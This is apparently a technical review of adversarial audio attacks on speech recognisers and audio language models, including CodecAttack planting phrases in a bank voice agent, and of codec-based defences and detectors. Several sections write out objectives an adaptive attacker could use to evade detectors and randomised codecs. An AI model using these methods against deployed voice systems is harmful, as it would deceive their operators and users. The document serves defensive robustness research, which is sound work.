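A latent-space attack changes a model's internal representation, called a latent, and decodes the result into audio. The other kind of attack searches over the waveform, as PGD does, but looks for the largest change in an encoder's output instead of a higher recogniser loss.

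A waveform attacker submits x + δ, keeping every sample within ε of the original recording x. A latent-space attacker submits G(E(x) + δ_z), where E is the encoder, G is the decoder and δ_z is the change to the representation. Because the decoder generates the whole recording, the result differs from x even when δ_z is zero, and limiting δ_z does not guarantee any fixed limit on how far the samples are from x.

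### Searching inside EnCodec

CodecAttack, the method introduced in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, is a targeted latent-space attack. It solves

minimise L(f(G(E(x) + δ_z)), y′) subject to |δ_z| ≤ ε_z for every entry

where f is a language model that accepts audio, y′ is the phrase the attacker wants it to output, and E and G come from EnCodec. The gradient with respect to δ_z is J_Gᵀ g. The encoder runs once at the start and the quantiser never runs, so the attacker has nothing to approximate.

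This convenience disappears if a neural codec C then processes the audio. The defended system computes f(C(G(E(x) + δ_z))), and if C is EnCodec the gradient becomes

J_Gᵀ J_Eᵀ J_Qᵀ J_Gᵀ g

The codec defence reintroduces the quantiser's Jacobian, J_Q, into the gradient, where it is still zero. A latent-space attacker must therefore either use a gradient surrogate or ignore the defence and hope that the perturbation survives it.

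CodecAttack uses a surrogate for Opus. After a warm-up on uncompressed audio, it alternates between uncompressed audio and audio passed through real Opus at a bitrate chosen at random from five settings between 16 and 128 kbps. On the backward pass, it treats Opus as the identity. This combines BPDA with EOT, averaging over bitrates instead of random noise.

The researchers attacked three audio language models, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, in simulated applications: a bank's voice agent, an interview screener and two music classifiers. They counted an attack as successful only if the target phrase appeared word for word in the model's output. They present CodecAttack as the first attack to survive codec compression, but Carlini and Wagner had already built examples to survive MP3 compression in 2018.

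### The comparison with a waveform attack

To test whether the latent space matters, they ran a waveform attack with the same optimiser, number of steps and Opus training as the latent attack. They matched the two attacks at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 5.8 decibels, which means the speech had less than four times the power of the perturbation. Both attacks targeted Qwen2-Audio in the banking application, with 50 tests each.

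| Opus bitrate | Latent success | Waveform success | Latent, relative to 192 kbps | Waveform, relative to 192 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kbps | 10% | 2% | 11% | 8% |
| 24 kbps | 44% | 18% | 50% | 69% |
| 32 kbps | 50% | 16% | 57% | 62% |
| 64 kbps | 80% | 24% | 91% | 92% |
| 96 kbps | 86% | 22% | 98% | 85% |
| 128 kbps | 88% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 192 kbps | 88% | 26% | 100% | 100% |

From 64 to 192 kbps, the latent attack succeeded in 80 to 88% of tests and the waveform attack in 22 to 26%. With 50 tests each, the gap is too large to be due to chance. Neither attack was optimised against MP3, yet over the same bitrates the latent attack succeeded in 74 to 90% of MP3 tests and the waveform attack in 22 to 24%.

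The researchers conclude that compression discards waveform perturbations and transmits latent ones, but the last two columns of the table, calculated from their results, suggest otherwise. When the bitrate dropped from 192 to 24 or 32 kbps, the latent attack lost about half of its successes and the waveform attack lost about a third. The waveform counts are too small (13 successes out of 50 at best) to conclude that waveform perturbations survive better, but Opus did not selectively remove them.

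The waveform attack seems to have been weak even without Opus compression. The latent attack succeeded exactly as often at 192 kbps as it did uncompressed, so Opus at that rate has little effect on it. If the same is true of the waveform attack, it would succeed only about a quarter of the time without a codec. The comparison has no uncompressed result for the waveform attack to confirm this.

A white-box attack allowed a perturbation this large should do better. The latent attack outputs a waveform at the same SNR, so successful perturbations of that size existed and the waveform optimiser didn't find them. However, the waveform optimiser also had a limit on each sample, which some of those perturbations may have exceeded. BPDA+EOT underperformed on neural codecs in much the same way.

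EnCodec's representation may simply be easier to search than the waveform. It has 9,600 numbers per second (128 for each of 75 frames), compared with 24,000 audio samples, and every change to it passes through a decoder trained to produce plausible sound. The step sizes could also matter. A fairer test would tune the waveform attack until it worked reliably without compression, and only then add Opus.

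Whatever the reason for the gap, CodecAttack's own success rates show that MP3 and Opus at 64 kbps and above are poor protection against an attacker who prepares for compression and can use a loud perturbation.

### Where the perturbation puts its energy

*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* attributes the difference to frequency. Lossy codecs spend most of their bits on low frequencies, and the latent attack put 88.4% of its perturbation energy below 4 kHz, compared with 70.1% for the waveform attack. Within any one frequency band, Opus preserved the two perturbations about equally well. At 16 kbps, the cosine similarity between the perturbation before and after compression was about 0.76 below 400 Hz and about 0.3 above 4 kHz for both attacks.

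The low frequencies come mostly from EnCodec's decoder. Its measured response to each of the 128 numbers in a frame peaked between about 1.8 and 2.5 kHz. Even random changes to the representation put 92 to 93% of their energy below 4 kHz. Optimisation shifted the energy lower still, with 42% below 400 Hz in this analysis, compared with about 21% for random changes.

This account cannot explain most of the gap between the attacks, though it is a sensible explanation of why a latent perturbation tends to survive compression. Removing everything above 4 kHz would weaken the waveform perturbation by about 1.5 decibels and the latent one by about 0.5, a difference of one decibel. The gap also grows with bitrate, from 8 percentage points at 16 kbps to 62 at 192 kbps, whereas under this account it should be widest at low bitrates, where Opus discards the most.

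The researchers also tested the latent attack without any Opus training, on Qwen2-Audio with 40 music recordings. It succeeded every time on uncompressed audio and never at 16, 24 or 32 kbps. With training at varied bitrates, it succeeded 17.5%, 40% and 60% of the time at those three bitrates, respectively. Perturbing EnCodec's representation was therefore not enough to survive low-bitrate compression without training against Opus.

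This training worked even though it treats Opus as the identity, a surrogate that did poorly on Opus in earlier work. Opus follows the waveform much more closely at 64 or 128 kbps than at the 4.5 kbps that Prescott and colleagues tested, which would make the identity a better approximation at the higher bitrates.

By contrast, against AAC, the successor to MP3, the latent attack succeeded in at most 2% of tests at every bitrate in the matched comparison, and the waveform attack never succeeded. But this depended on the victim model. In the same banking application, Qwen2.5-Omni still produced the target phrase 54 to 66% of the time after AAC at 64 kbps or more. With music as the carrier, the attack on Qwen2-Audio also kept much of its effect.

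The proposed reason is that AAC's model of hearing removes energy around 1 to 2.5 kHz, and that speech, unlike music, has too little bass to mask a perturbation at lower frequencies. To test this, the researchers divided the distance AAC moved the victim model's internal representation by the distance the attack had moved it. For Qwen2-Audio on speech, the ratio was 0.103 at 96, 128 and 192 kbps. Identical values at such different bitrates suggest that the AAC encoder produced nearly the same audio each time, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of higher bitrates.

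### How loud the attack is

The budget ε_z applies to EnCodec's internal representation, so it cannot be compared with an ε on the waveform, but audio quality gives a rough common scale. At the main setting, ε_z = 1.0, the attacked banking recordings had an average PESQ of 1.69, close to the 1.59 that Prescott and colleagues measured for PGD on Whisper at their largest budget. STOI, an automatic estimate of intelligibility with a maximum of 1, was 0.90, so the words should remain understandable despite obvious distortion.

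Halving the budget raised PESQ to 2.63 but reduced success on Qwen2-Audio from 88% to 58% without compression and from 80% to 48% through Opus at 64 kbps. For the copyright classifier, the average SNR at ε_z = 1.0 was 0 dB, so the perturbation was about as powerful as the music. The researchers accept that a perturbation in the bands a codec preserves will be audible. They also write that casual listeners would not find the music obviously corrupted, but they report no listening test.

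The perturbations worked only on the model they had been optimised for. An attacker would need the victim's weights, or a way to optimise against several models at once.

### No test through a neural codec's quantiser

*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* does not run CodecAttack's finished audio through EnCodec with the quantiser switched on, which is the obvious experiment for a codec defence. All of its compression tests, including those in the appendices, use Opus, MP3 or AAC, yet the paper claims that the perturbation survives both neural and traditional codecs.

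Two appendix experiments search in Mimi's or DAC's representation instead of EnCodec's, but they also skip RVQ and again pass the finished audio through Opus, MP3 and AAC, so they do not supply the missing test. Without compression, the attack succeeded on all 19 music recordings with EnCodec's representation and on seven each with Mimi's and DAC's.

These rates are not a fair comparison of the three codecs. The researchers say they scaled the budgets to the natural spread of each representation, but by their own numbers the budget was 2% of a standard deviation for EnCodec, about 120% for DAC and 400% for Mimi. Either at least one of the reported numbers is wrong or the scaling did not work as described.

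An attack that succeeds through Opus may still fail through a neural codec, for two reasons. When the defender encodes the attacker's audio again, the encoder may not recover E(x) + δ_z, because it is not an exact inverse of the decoder. Even if it did, the quantiser could still erase the change. In the one-number quantiser from earlier, suppose the attacker moves the representation from 0.62 to 0.80. Without quantisation, the decoder can turn 0.80 into harmful audio. But the defender's RVQ turns both values into 0.7, which removes the attacker's change. If the attacker had moved the representation to 0.90, the RVQ would have output 1.0.

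Whether the perturbation survives therefore depends on its size relative to the quantisation cells, whose size depends on RVQ depth. Sadasivan and colleagues tested their attack by running its audio through EnCodec at several depths. The same test on CodecAttack's saved audio would need one codec pass per file at each depth. If the perturbation did not survive, the attacker could include EnCodec in the optimisation, replacing the Opus surrogate with a straight-through or softened quantiser.

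The victim models also limit what we can conclude about speech recognition from these results. An untargeted version of the attack might work with a much quieter perturbation, but the experiments did not measure WER, so we cannot tell how much quieter it could be.

### Two attacks that decode from other representations

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked transcription in this way, but without a codec. The attack extracted features from the speech model WavLM and perturbed them by up to 10% of their overall size. A vocoder, a network that generates audio from features, then converted them back into speech. The attack was untargeted and was optimised on the small version of Whisper, without modelling any defence.

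On LibriSpeech recordings, the attack raised WER from 4.75% to 75.43%. The same pipeline without the attack loss gave 6.6%, so the vocoder caused few of the errors. People who transcribed the attacked audio had a WER of 5.47%. Ten volunteers compared attacked recordings with the originals and heard no difference in 86% of pairs.

Liao and colleagues then tested Whisper with defences in front of it. AudioPure, which applies diffusion purification to audio, reduced WER under ordinary PGD from 61.06% to 8.38%. Against AudioPure, the strongest waveform attack they tried still reached a WER of 42.38%, and their own attack reached 70.86%. Against a low-pass filter, their attack still reached a WER of 68.39%.

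This attack is non-adaptive, and both neural codecs and AudioPure handled non-adaptive PGD well. But like AudioPure, a neural codec might fail on vocoder-made audio, because the audio already sounds like natural speech and leaves little for a learned reconstruction to correct. Mimi is a particularly interesting case because its first codebook learned to match WavLM features, which are what this attack changes. Liao and colleagues did not test any neural codec, so this is a guess.

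The attack also isn't limited by an ε budget. It regenerates every sample, so the waveform may be far from the original even when listeners can't tell them apart. Robustness at ε = 0.01 therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to this kind of audio.

To make attacks faster, Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, trained a network to produce a perturbation for DAC's continuous representation in a single pass, which takes less than 7 milliseconds per recording. They tested the attack on recognising single-word commands, urban scenes and environmental sounds, and on verifying a speaker's identity, but not on transcribing sentences.

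The network's targeted attacks succeeded on 77.65% of spoken commands, compared with 93.56% for an earlier waveform generator. In the other tasks, they succeeded on 94% to 99.8% of recordings. Untargeted success rates were higher, from 96.58% to 100%. The paper reports no measure of audio quality, so it is hard to know what the perturbed audio sounds like. It also includes no control showing how the classifiers perform on unperturbed audio passed through DAC, and it does not test the attacks with compression applied after decoding.

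Bhattacharya and colleagues credit the result partly to the compactness of DAC's representation. The representation is compact in its number of frames, but in the 24 kHz version each frame holds 1,024 values before quantisation. That is 76,800 values a second, about three times the number of audio samples. If DAC's latent space is a good place to search, it is unlikely to be because it has fewer dimensions than the audio.

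### Pushing an encoder's output away from clean speech

The second kind of attack leaves the decoder out. T-SemAttack, introduced in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, adds an ordinary perturbation to the waveform and measures the damage inside several encoders. If F_k(x) is the output of encoder k, the core of the attack is

minimise Σₖ cos(F_k(x), F_k(x + δ)) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

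A cosine of 1 means the attacked representation points in the same direction as the clean one, and lower values mean the two directions differ more. Two smaller terms penalise the perturbation's total energy and any energy above the level the speech would mask. The attacker needs neither the transcript nor the target recogniser.

The sum includes four representations, which come from Whisper's encoder, the speech model HuBERT, a simple summary of the spectrum, and S3Tokenizer, which turns speech into tokens for a speech-synthesis system. Using several should favour perturbations that confuse speech encoders in general. The budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is 1.5 times the highest that Prescott and colleagues used. Listeners rated the quality of the attacked audio 3.01 out of 5, and the researchers say they aimed to keep the audio usable, not to make the perturbation imperceptible.

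They tested the attack on seven recognisers that it had not used, including recent open models such as Qwen3-ASR and VibeVoice-ASR and three commercial services. On English speech from one speaker, WER ranged from 20.0% to 63.6%, with an average of 40.6%. The average was 2.5% on clean audio and 3.6% with Gaussian noise that was slightly louder than the attack. (The paper's own average, 61.3%, also covers Whisper and HuBERT, whose encoders the attack had optimised against.)

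The perturbation's effect depends on its timing as well as its shape. At full strength, it gave HuBERT a WER of 192.84%. Shifting the same perturbation in time reduced the WER to 13.92%, and noise of equal energy gave 9.83%.

T-SemAttack changed 99.88% of S3Tokenizer's tokens, while noise of equal energy changed 56.12%. S3Tokenizer is one of the four representations attacked, so this figure measures direct success, not transfer. It also reflects how far the attack moved the representation. In a separate measurement, the average cosine between the clean and attacked encoder outputs was about −0.25, so they pointed in slightly opposite directions.

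*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* notes that noise can change many tokens while downstream models still recover the words. But the WERs above cannot show how much the token changes matter, because HuBERT does not take S3Tokenizer's tokens as input.

How far an attack moves an encoder's representation is not a reliable measure of how much it harms the transcript either. At the final layer, the similarity between clean and attacked speech fell to 0.079 in HuBERT but only to 0.854 in Whisper, yet both recognisers had a WER above 100% on the single-speaker recordings. A small shift in the wrong direction can apparently damage a transcript as badly as a large one.

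An attacker could use the same objective on a codec defence by including the codec's encoder, E, among the F_k. This would avoid the need for a gradient through the quantiser, but it would reward crossing any cell boundary, including those between nearly identical sounds. Feng and colleagues' image-search results also favour modelling the quantiser.

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it suits DAC, which chooses codebook entries by angle, better than EnCodec, which chooses them by distance. This holds only if the attacker computes the similarity after DAC's projection.

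The researchers also used T-SemAttack to train a more robust tokeniser called ROSETok. They tried several ways of cleaning the attacked audio, but none of them put a neural codec in front of a recogniser. The closest was AudioPure. On English speech from several speakers, it reduced VibeVoice-ASR's WER from 103.9% to 21.6%, while Gaussian noise reduced it from 103.9% to 8.7%.

AudioPure removed most of the effect of T-SemAttack, which adds its perturbation to the waveform, but hardly any of the effect of Liao and colleagues' attack, which generates new speech from altered features. The recognisers, recordings and perturbation sizes all differed, so this is only weak evidence that the type of attack explains the difference. If neural codecs behave the same way, an attack that decodes from a learned representation would be harder for them to remove than one added to the waveform.

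## Detection, randomness and retraining as stronger defences

A fixed codec is easier to attack because an adaptive attacker knows exactly how it will process the audio. An operator can make the attack harder by checking whether the codec changes the transcript, choosing the codec at random, or training a codec that is less sensitive to perturbations. Each change gives the attacker a different problem to solve, so attacks designed for the original defence are no longer a fair test.

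### Comparing transcripts with and without the codec

A codec usually changes the transcript of attacked audio more than that of clean audio. An operator can therefore transcribe each recording twice, once directly and once through the codec, and flag it if the results differ too much:

flag x if CER(f(x), f(C(x))) > t

Here CER is the number of character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one, and t is a threshold.

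*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) built this detector with five simpler transformations in place of the neural codec. One lowers and restores the sampling rate, another rounds the samples to 6 bits, and a third turns down the highest and lowest frequencies. The other two are the closest to a neural codec because they rebuild the speech from a compact description. Mel inversion estimates a waveform from a coarse spectrogram. Linear predictive coding (LPC) keeps only the settings of a filter that models the vocal tract, then passes random noise through that filter to rebuild the speech.

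Against non-adaptive attacks on 100 recordings, the detectors were 95 to 100% accurate when the attacker planted a phrase, but only 83 to 92% accurate when the attack was untargeted, meaning it aimed only to cause errors. Untargeted attacks garble the original words instead of replacing them, so the two transcripts differ less. This difference in accuracy matters for codec defences because Prescott and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks.

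A threshold on character edits can also miss small changes that reverse the meaning. Suppose an attack makes the recogniser output "do not stop the car" and the codec restores "stop the car". The transcripts differ by 7 characters out of 19, or 0.37. The threshold for LPC was 0.38, so the LPC detector would not flag the recording. Using the codec's transcript for unflagged audio would help in this case, but not if the attack also survives the codec.

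An attacker who knows about the detector and wants to plant the phrase y′ needs it in both transcripts:

minimise L(f(x + δ), y′) + L(f(C(x + δ)), y′) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

If both transcripts equal y′, they agree perfectly and no threshold will catch them. An untargeted attacker can't simply raise both losses, because the two transcripts might go wrong in different ways. They need a penalty for disagreement:

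maximise L(f(x + δ), y) + L(f(C(x + δ)), y) − λ D(f(x + δ), f(C(x + δ)))

D is a differentiable measure of the difference between the recogniser's two sets of predictions, and λ sets its weight. Alternatively, the attacker can use the targeted version with any wrong phrase as the target. With a neural codec, the terms that involve C still need a gradient surrogate.

Hussain and colleagues ran the targeted version of the attack against DeepSpeech. Each time the attack succeeded, it lowered its limit on the size of the perturbation, so the average final size roughly indicates how large a perturbation it needed. The table gives sizes on the scale from -1 to 1. AUC here is the probability that an attacked recording produces a larger disagreement than a clean one.

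| Transformation | Starting limit | Average perturbation | Exact phrase after transformation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 0.0025 | – | – |
| Filtering | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 72% | 0.45 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 0.015 | 0.0066 | 81% | 0.11 |
| Resampling | 0.015 | 0.010 | 78% | 0.31 |
| LPC | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0% | 0.97 |
| LPC | 0.12 | 0.066 | 73% | 0.21 |
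| Mel inversion | 0.12 | 0.075 | 31% | 0.48 |

The first three transformations failed against fairly small perturbations. An AUC of 0.11 means that attacked recordings usually gave more consistent transcripts than clean ones. LPC and Mel inversion failed only when the perturbation was more than 25 times as large as that needed without a defence, which makes it considerably harder for an attacker to produce an exact phrase with a quiet perturbation.

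The LPC result depended heavily on how the attack computed the gradient, though. Hussain and colleagues first treated LPC as the identity on the backward pass, and the detector caught every attack, even at a limit of 0.49, where the perturbation's peak was louder than the speech's. They then wrote a differentiable version of LPC for the backward pass, and an average perturbation of 0.066 was enough to break the detector. A better attack might lower the figures for LPC and Mel inversion further.

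A detector like this needs a second pass through the recogniser and sometimes flags clean recordings. If one recording in a thousand is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean audio, it will raise about ten false alarms for every attack it catches. If the operator rejects flagged audio, an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service still succeeds.

### Neural codecs as detectors in speaker verification

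The clearest evidence on neural codecs as detectors comes from speaker verification, which checks whether a recording matches an enrolled person's voice by computing a single similarity score, s. In *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) passed each recording through a codec, computed a new score, s′, and flagged the recording if |s − s′| exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold using only genuine recordings, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

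The paper compares 15 versions of six codecs. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a mid-sized attack budget, a 16 kHz version of DAC with 12 codebooks caught between 95 and 96% of attacks. EnCodec, running at 1.5 kbps with two codebooks, caught only 14.87%. It changed the scores of genuine recordings so much that they overlapped with those of attacked recordings. An EnCodec baseline elsewhere in the paper caught 90.71% at a larger attack budget, so the poor result is probably due more to the low bitrate than to EnCodec itself.

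DAC was far better at detecting attacks than at repairing the audio. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where a verification system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often. The attack raised EER from 2.88% to 90.57%, and passing the audio through DAC lowered it only to 29.31%, about ten times the rate before the attack. Detection can work even when the codec doesn't restore the right answer, as long as the score moves further for attacked audio than for genuine audio. This favours a codec that leaves genuine speech nearly unchanged, so the best RVQ depth for detection may be greater than the best depth for cleaning.

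*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a different codec, SpeechTokenizer, which detected 95.95% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%.

The attacks in both experiments ignored the detector. An impostor who knew about it would solve

maximise s(x + δ) subject to |s(x + δ) − s(C(x + δ))| ≤ t

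along with the usual limit on δ. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021), which described an earlier detector of this kind, left attackers who know the method to future work, and Chen and colleagues did not test them either. This version may be easier to evade than the transcript detector, because the attacker has to match two numbers instead of two whole sentences. Detection rates above 95% are therefore good news only against attackers who don't know about the detector.

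### Choosing the codec at random

An operator can also keep the attacker from knowing which system they will face. For each recording, the operator draws a setting t at random, which might decide the codec, the RVQ depth N or some added noise. A white-box attacker knows the possible settings and their probabilities but not the draw, so they maximise the average loss:

maximise E_t[L(f(C_t(x + δ)), y)] subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

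This is the original use of EOT, averaging over the defender's random choices rather than over noise that the attacker adds to a fixed codec. At each step, the attacker draws K settings and averages their gradients. Computing each gradient still requires a surrogate for the quantiser.

The computation per step grows in proportion to K, while the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√K, so halving the error takes four times as many passes. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the gradient at one audio sample has a standard deviation across settings five times its average. If the averaged gradient is roughly Gaussian, one draw gives the correct sign 58% of the time, eight draws 71% and 64 draws about 95%. With 64 draws, a 100-step attack takes 6,400 codec passes per recording.

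That probably overstates the protection. PGD adds up many steps, so some of the sampling errors cancel even when K is small. If the operator varies only the depth, among, say, nine values, the attacker can run all nine at every step and compute the average exactly. This takes 900 passes in total, slightly more than the 800 that Prescott and colleagues used against a fixed codec.

Randomness helps more if perturbations that work on one setting fail on the others. Suppose an attacker can raise the WER to 50% through either of two codecs, but with a perturbation that gives only 10% through the other. If no perturbation works well on both, switching at random keeps the average WER at about 30%. But if some perturbation gives 45% on both, switching lowers the WER by only five points. Mixing in a weak codec could even give a higher WER than always using the better one. CodecAttack, the latent-space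 attack trained on randomly chosen Opus bitrates, suggests that an attacker can find perturbations that work across several settings of one codec, though its perturbations were loud.

An attacker who can submit a recording repeatedly also has a better chance of success. If a planted phrase gets through on 10% of draws, it has a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts.

The LPC detector in *WaveGuard* would be randomised in normal use, because random noise drives its filter. But for the adaptive attack, Hussain and colleagues fixed the random seed in both the defence and the attack, so the attacker knew the noise exactly. With fresh noise for each recording, the attacker might have needed a larger perturbation.

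### Added noise against an attacker who knows about it

Bai and colleagues measured how well Gaussian noise, a random defence, works when the attacker accounts for it. The task is again speaker verification, so the results are EERs, not WERs. They used 4,000 trials and a 50-step attack with momentum, which works like PGD but follows a running sum of past gradients. In the defender-aware version, the attacker computed gradients through both the defence and the verifier.

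| Defence | No attack | Attack that ignores the defence | Defender-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| DAC | 1.70% | 18.85% | not tested |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.50% | 9.85% | not tested |
| AcademiCodec | 5.35% | 8.65% | not tested |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| PnP-Diff-2 | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

PnP-Diff-2 is the researchers' own method, in which a network trained on attacked speech predicts part of the noise to add. They did not include the codecs in the defender-aware test, so the paper doesn't show how a codec would fare. Against attacks that ignored the defence, all three codecs did worse than simply adding noise.

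The noise then lost most of its protective effect, with EER rising from 3.80% to 41.60%. Bai and colleagues do not describe averaging over several noise draws per step. But their momentum setting keeps old gradients at full weight, so if the noise was redrawn at each step, the attack was already averaging over draws across steps. Using several draws per step might make the attack stronger.

AudioPure's much lower figure of 10.40% looks suspicious. In this setting it adds a little noise and then takes one denoising step, which has little effect. On attacked audio, AudioPure's output had a PESQ of 1.442, compared with 1.437 for the plain noise defence. Skipping the denoising step changed AudioPure's EER under the ordinary attack only from 3.85% to 4.05%. Two defences that treat audio so similarly should not differ fourfold against a good adaptive attack. The gap more likely arose because gradients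 through the denoiser were less useful to the attacker. An easy way to check this would be to test AudioPure on the perturbations made for the noise defence.

The perturbations made to beat the noise defence had very little effect on the verifier without noise, giving an EER of only 2.40%. A detector that compared the scores with and without noise might catch many of them. To get past both defences, an attacker would have to fool the verifier with and without noise at once, which combines the detector's objective with the average over the noise. Bai and colleagues did not test this combination, but it looks like a promising use of randomness.

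### Training a codec to tolerate small changes

Retraining changes the codec's weights, but the attacker's objective is still to maximise L(f(C(x + δ)), y). The attacker needs to use the new codec's gradients, because perturbations made for another model may fail on the retrained codec even if it has many weaknesses of its own.

Codecs differ a good deal even in their robustness to ordinary noise. *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs* (2025) found that noise degraded the output of SpeechTokenizer and HiFi-Codec much more than that of other codecs. Its comparison of HiFi-Codec with EnCodec at similar bitrates also showed that a codec that reproduces clean speech well isn't always robust to noise.

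Zheng, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness for Neural Speech Codecs*, looked at what noise does inside EnCodec. They added mild background noise to speech and checked the first codebook's choices. When the choice changed, the new entry was usually among the ten closest to the clean vector. So they trained the codec to expect such swaps. During training, the quantiser picks at random from the ten nearest entries, with probability

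P_j ∝ exp(−‖r − e_j‖/τ)

These weights resemble those in SoftVQ-PGD, but the quantiser draws one entry instead of averaging the entries. Training uses only clean speech, starting with swaps in the last codebook and working back to the first. After training, the codec chooses the nearest entry again.

The improvement was consistent but small. With noise 15 decibels below the speech, EnCodec's PESQ rose from 2.399 to 2.466, and on clean speech it rose from 3.410 to 3.552. Training directly on the test noises raised noisy PESQ much more, to 2.970, but lowered clean PESQ to 3.179.

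At each stage, the training randomly swaps codes in one codebook and updates only the parts of the codec that come after it. It therefore mostly makes the decoder more tolerant of neighbouring codes and does little to stop the codes from changing. That could weaken an attack that relies on flipping a code to its neighbour. However, a decoder that responds more smoothly to code changes might also make the straight-through estimator more accurate, which would help the attacker. Zheng and colleagues measured audio quality under everyday noise, but did not test adversarial perturbations or measure WER.

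### ROSETok

ROSETok, the tokeniser introduced in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, is the retrained codec with the most relevant test. It has DAC's architecture, with nine codebooks, and the researchers trained it in two stages:

1. The first stage used about 96,700 hours of English and Chinese speech. The codec received speech with Gaussian noise added and had to reconstruct the clean version. At the same time, its encoder had to match what Whisper's encoder produces for the clean speech, a technique called distillation. The loss for this part is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two representations. The result is ROSETok-Base.
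2. The researchers then attacked 2,000 LibriSpeech recordings with T-SemAttack, their attack on speech encoders, and fine-tuned the codec to recover the clean audio and its Whisper representation. This gave ROSETok-AAF, for "attack-aware fine-tuning".

Smaller versions trained for comparison suggest that both parts of the first stage are necessary. Without noisy training, the score for recognising the intent of noisy spoken commands fell from 60.0 to 11.4. Without distillation, the score was only 7.1 even on clean commands.

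The next table compares the full models with ordinary DAC and with StableToken, a tokeniser designed to give stable codes under noise. The STOI scores are for the decoded audio. For the command scores, the researchers trained a small language model on features of clean speech and then tested it on features of clean, noisy or attacked speech.

| Codec | STOI: clean | STOI: noise | STOI: T-SemAttack | Commands: clean | Commands: noise | Commands: T-SemAttack |
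|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 0.943 | 0.891 | 0.830 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| StableToken | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.592 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok-Base | 0.966 | 0.950 | 0.842 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok-AAF | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.903 | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken's command score barely changes under noise but drops from 96.7 to 35.0 under attack. Fine-tuning raised ROSETok's score under attack by 15.5 points but lowered its score under noise by 3.6 points.

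The researchers did not attack ROSETok through its own gradients. T-SemAttack optimised its perturbations on other encoders, and the AAF version of ROSETok was trained on perturbations from this attack. The AAF version's 77.9 therefore shows that the codec learned to handle one kind of perturbation. The 62.4 for ROSETok-Base is better evidence of general robustness, because Gaussian noise was the only perturbation in its training. Even so, it measures how well perturbations made for other encoders transfer to this one. The researchers warn that ROSETok's robustness depends on its training data and the assumed attacker, and that it is not a complete defence.

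An easy first attack for a white-box attacker would be to push ROSETok's encoder output away from its clean value, as T-SemAttack does with other encoders. Another would be to put a speech recogniser after ROSETok and run SoftVQ-PGD through both. Distillation may help attackers who lack ROSETok's weights, since it makes the encoder resemble Whisper's, which anyone can download.

The command scores also omit most of a codec defence, because they come from the encoder's features before quantisation and so don't test the quantiser or decoder. The researchers also tested StableToken's features after quantisation, where the score under attack was 27.9, down from 35.0 before quantisation. STOI does cover the whole codec, but nobody transcribed ROSETok's decoded audio to see how many words could still be recognised.

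A stronger version of the second stage would use adversarial training, which keeps generating new perturbations against the codec's current weights. The existing fine-tuning took 2,000 steps of 64 recordings, compared with 200,000 steps of 128 in the first stage. If each recording needed ten attack steps, the extra computation would be only about a twentieth of the first stage's, which suggests that compute isn't the main obstacle.

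## How a white-box robustness claim is tested

A white-box test of a codec defence produces a word error rate (WER), but that number depends on the attack as well as the defence. For any recording and budget ε, some allowed perturbation causes the most errors. No attack can try every perturbation, so

WER the attack achieves ≤ highest WER possible within ε

A high WER shows that the system is vulnerable, but a low WER could mean either that the system is robust or that the attack searched badly. Experimenters therefore have to test the attack too. The available checks can expose a bad search, but even together they can't prove that a search was good.

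Researchers developed most of these checks on image classifiers. Besides Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's work on gradient masking, the usual references are *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites all three for the observation that a defence often looks stronger than it is when nobody has tailored a strong attack to it. It gives an example from diffusion purification, in which Lee and Kim defeated a method called DiffPure and proposed an improved one, but tested the new method only with the attack that had defeated the original.

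### Is the loss moving?

The attacker tries to raise the loss L(f(C(x + δ)), y), so the simplest check is to record it after every step, always using the real codec. If the loss stays flat, the attack is failing. Prescott and colleagues diagnosed the problem with BPDA+EOT this way.

It is harder to say how far the loss should move, but one useful reference point is the loss from the non-adaptive PGD perturbation after it passes through the same codec. If that loss is higher than the adaptive attack's, the adaptive attack has failed to optimise well, because a higher-loss perturbation was available within the same budget. If the adaptive attack reaches a higher loss but a lower WER than the non-adaptive one, the optimiser is working and the loss is a poor proxy for transcription errors. These problems need different fixes, and WER alone does not distinguish them.

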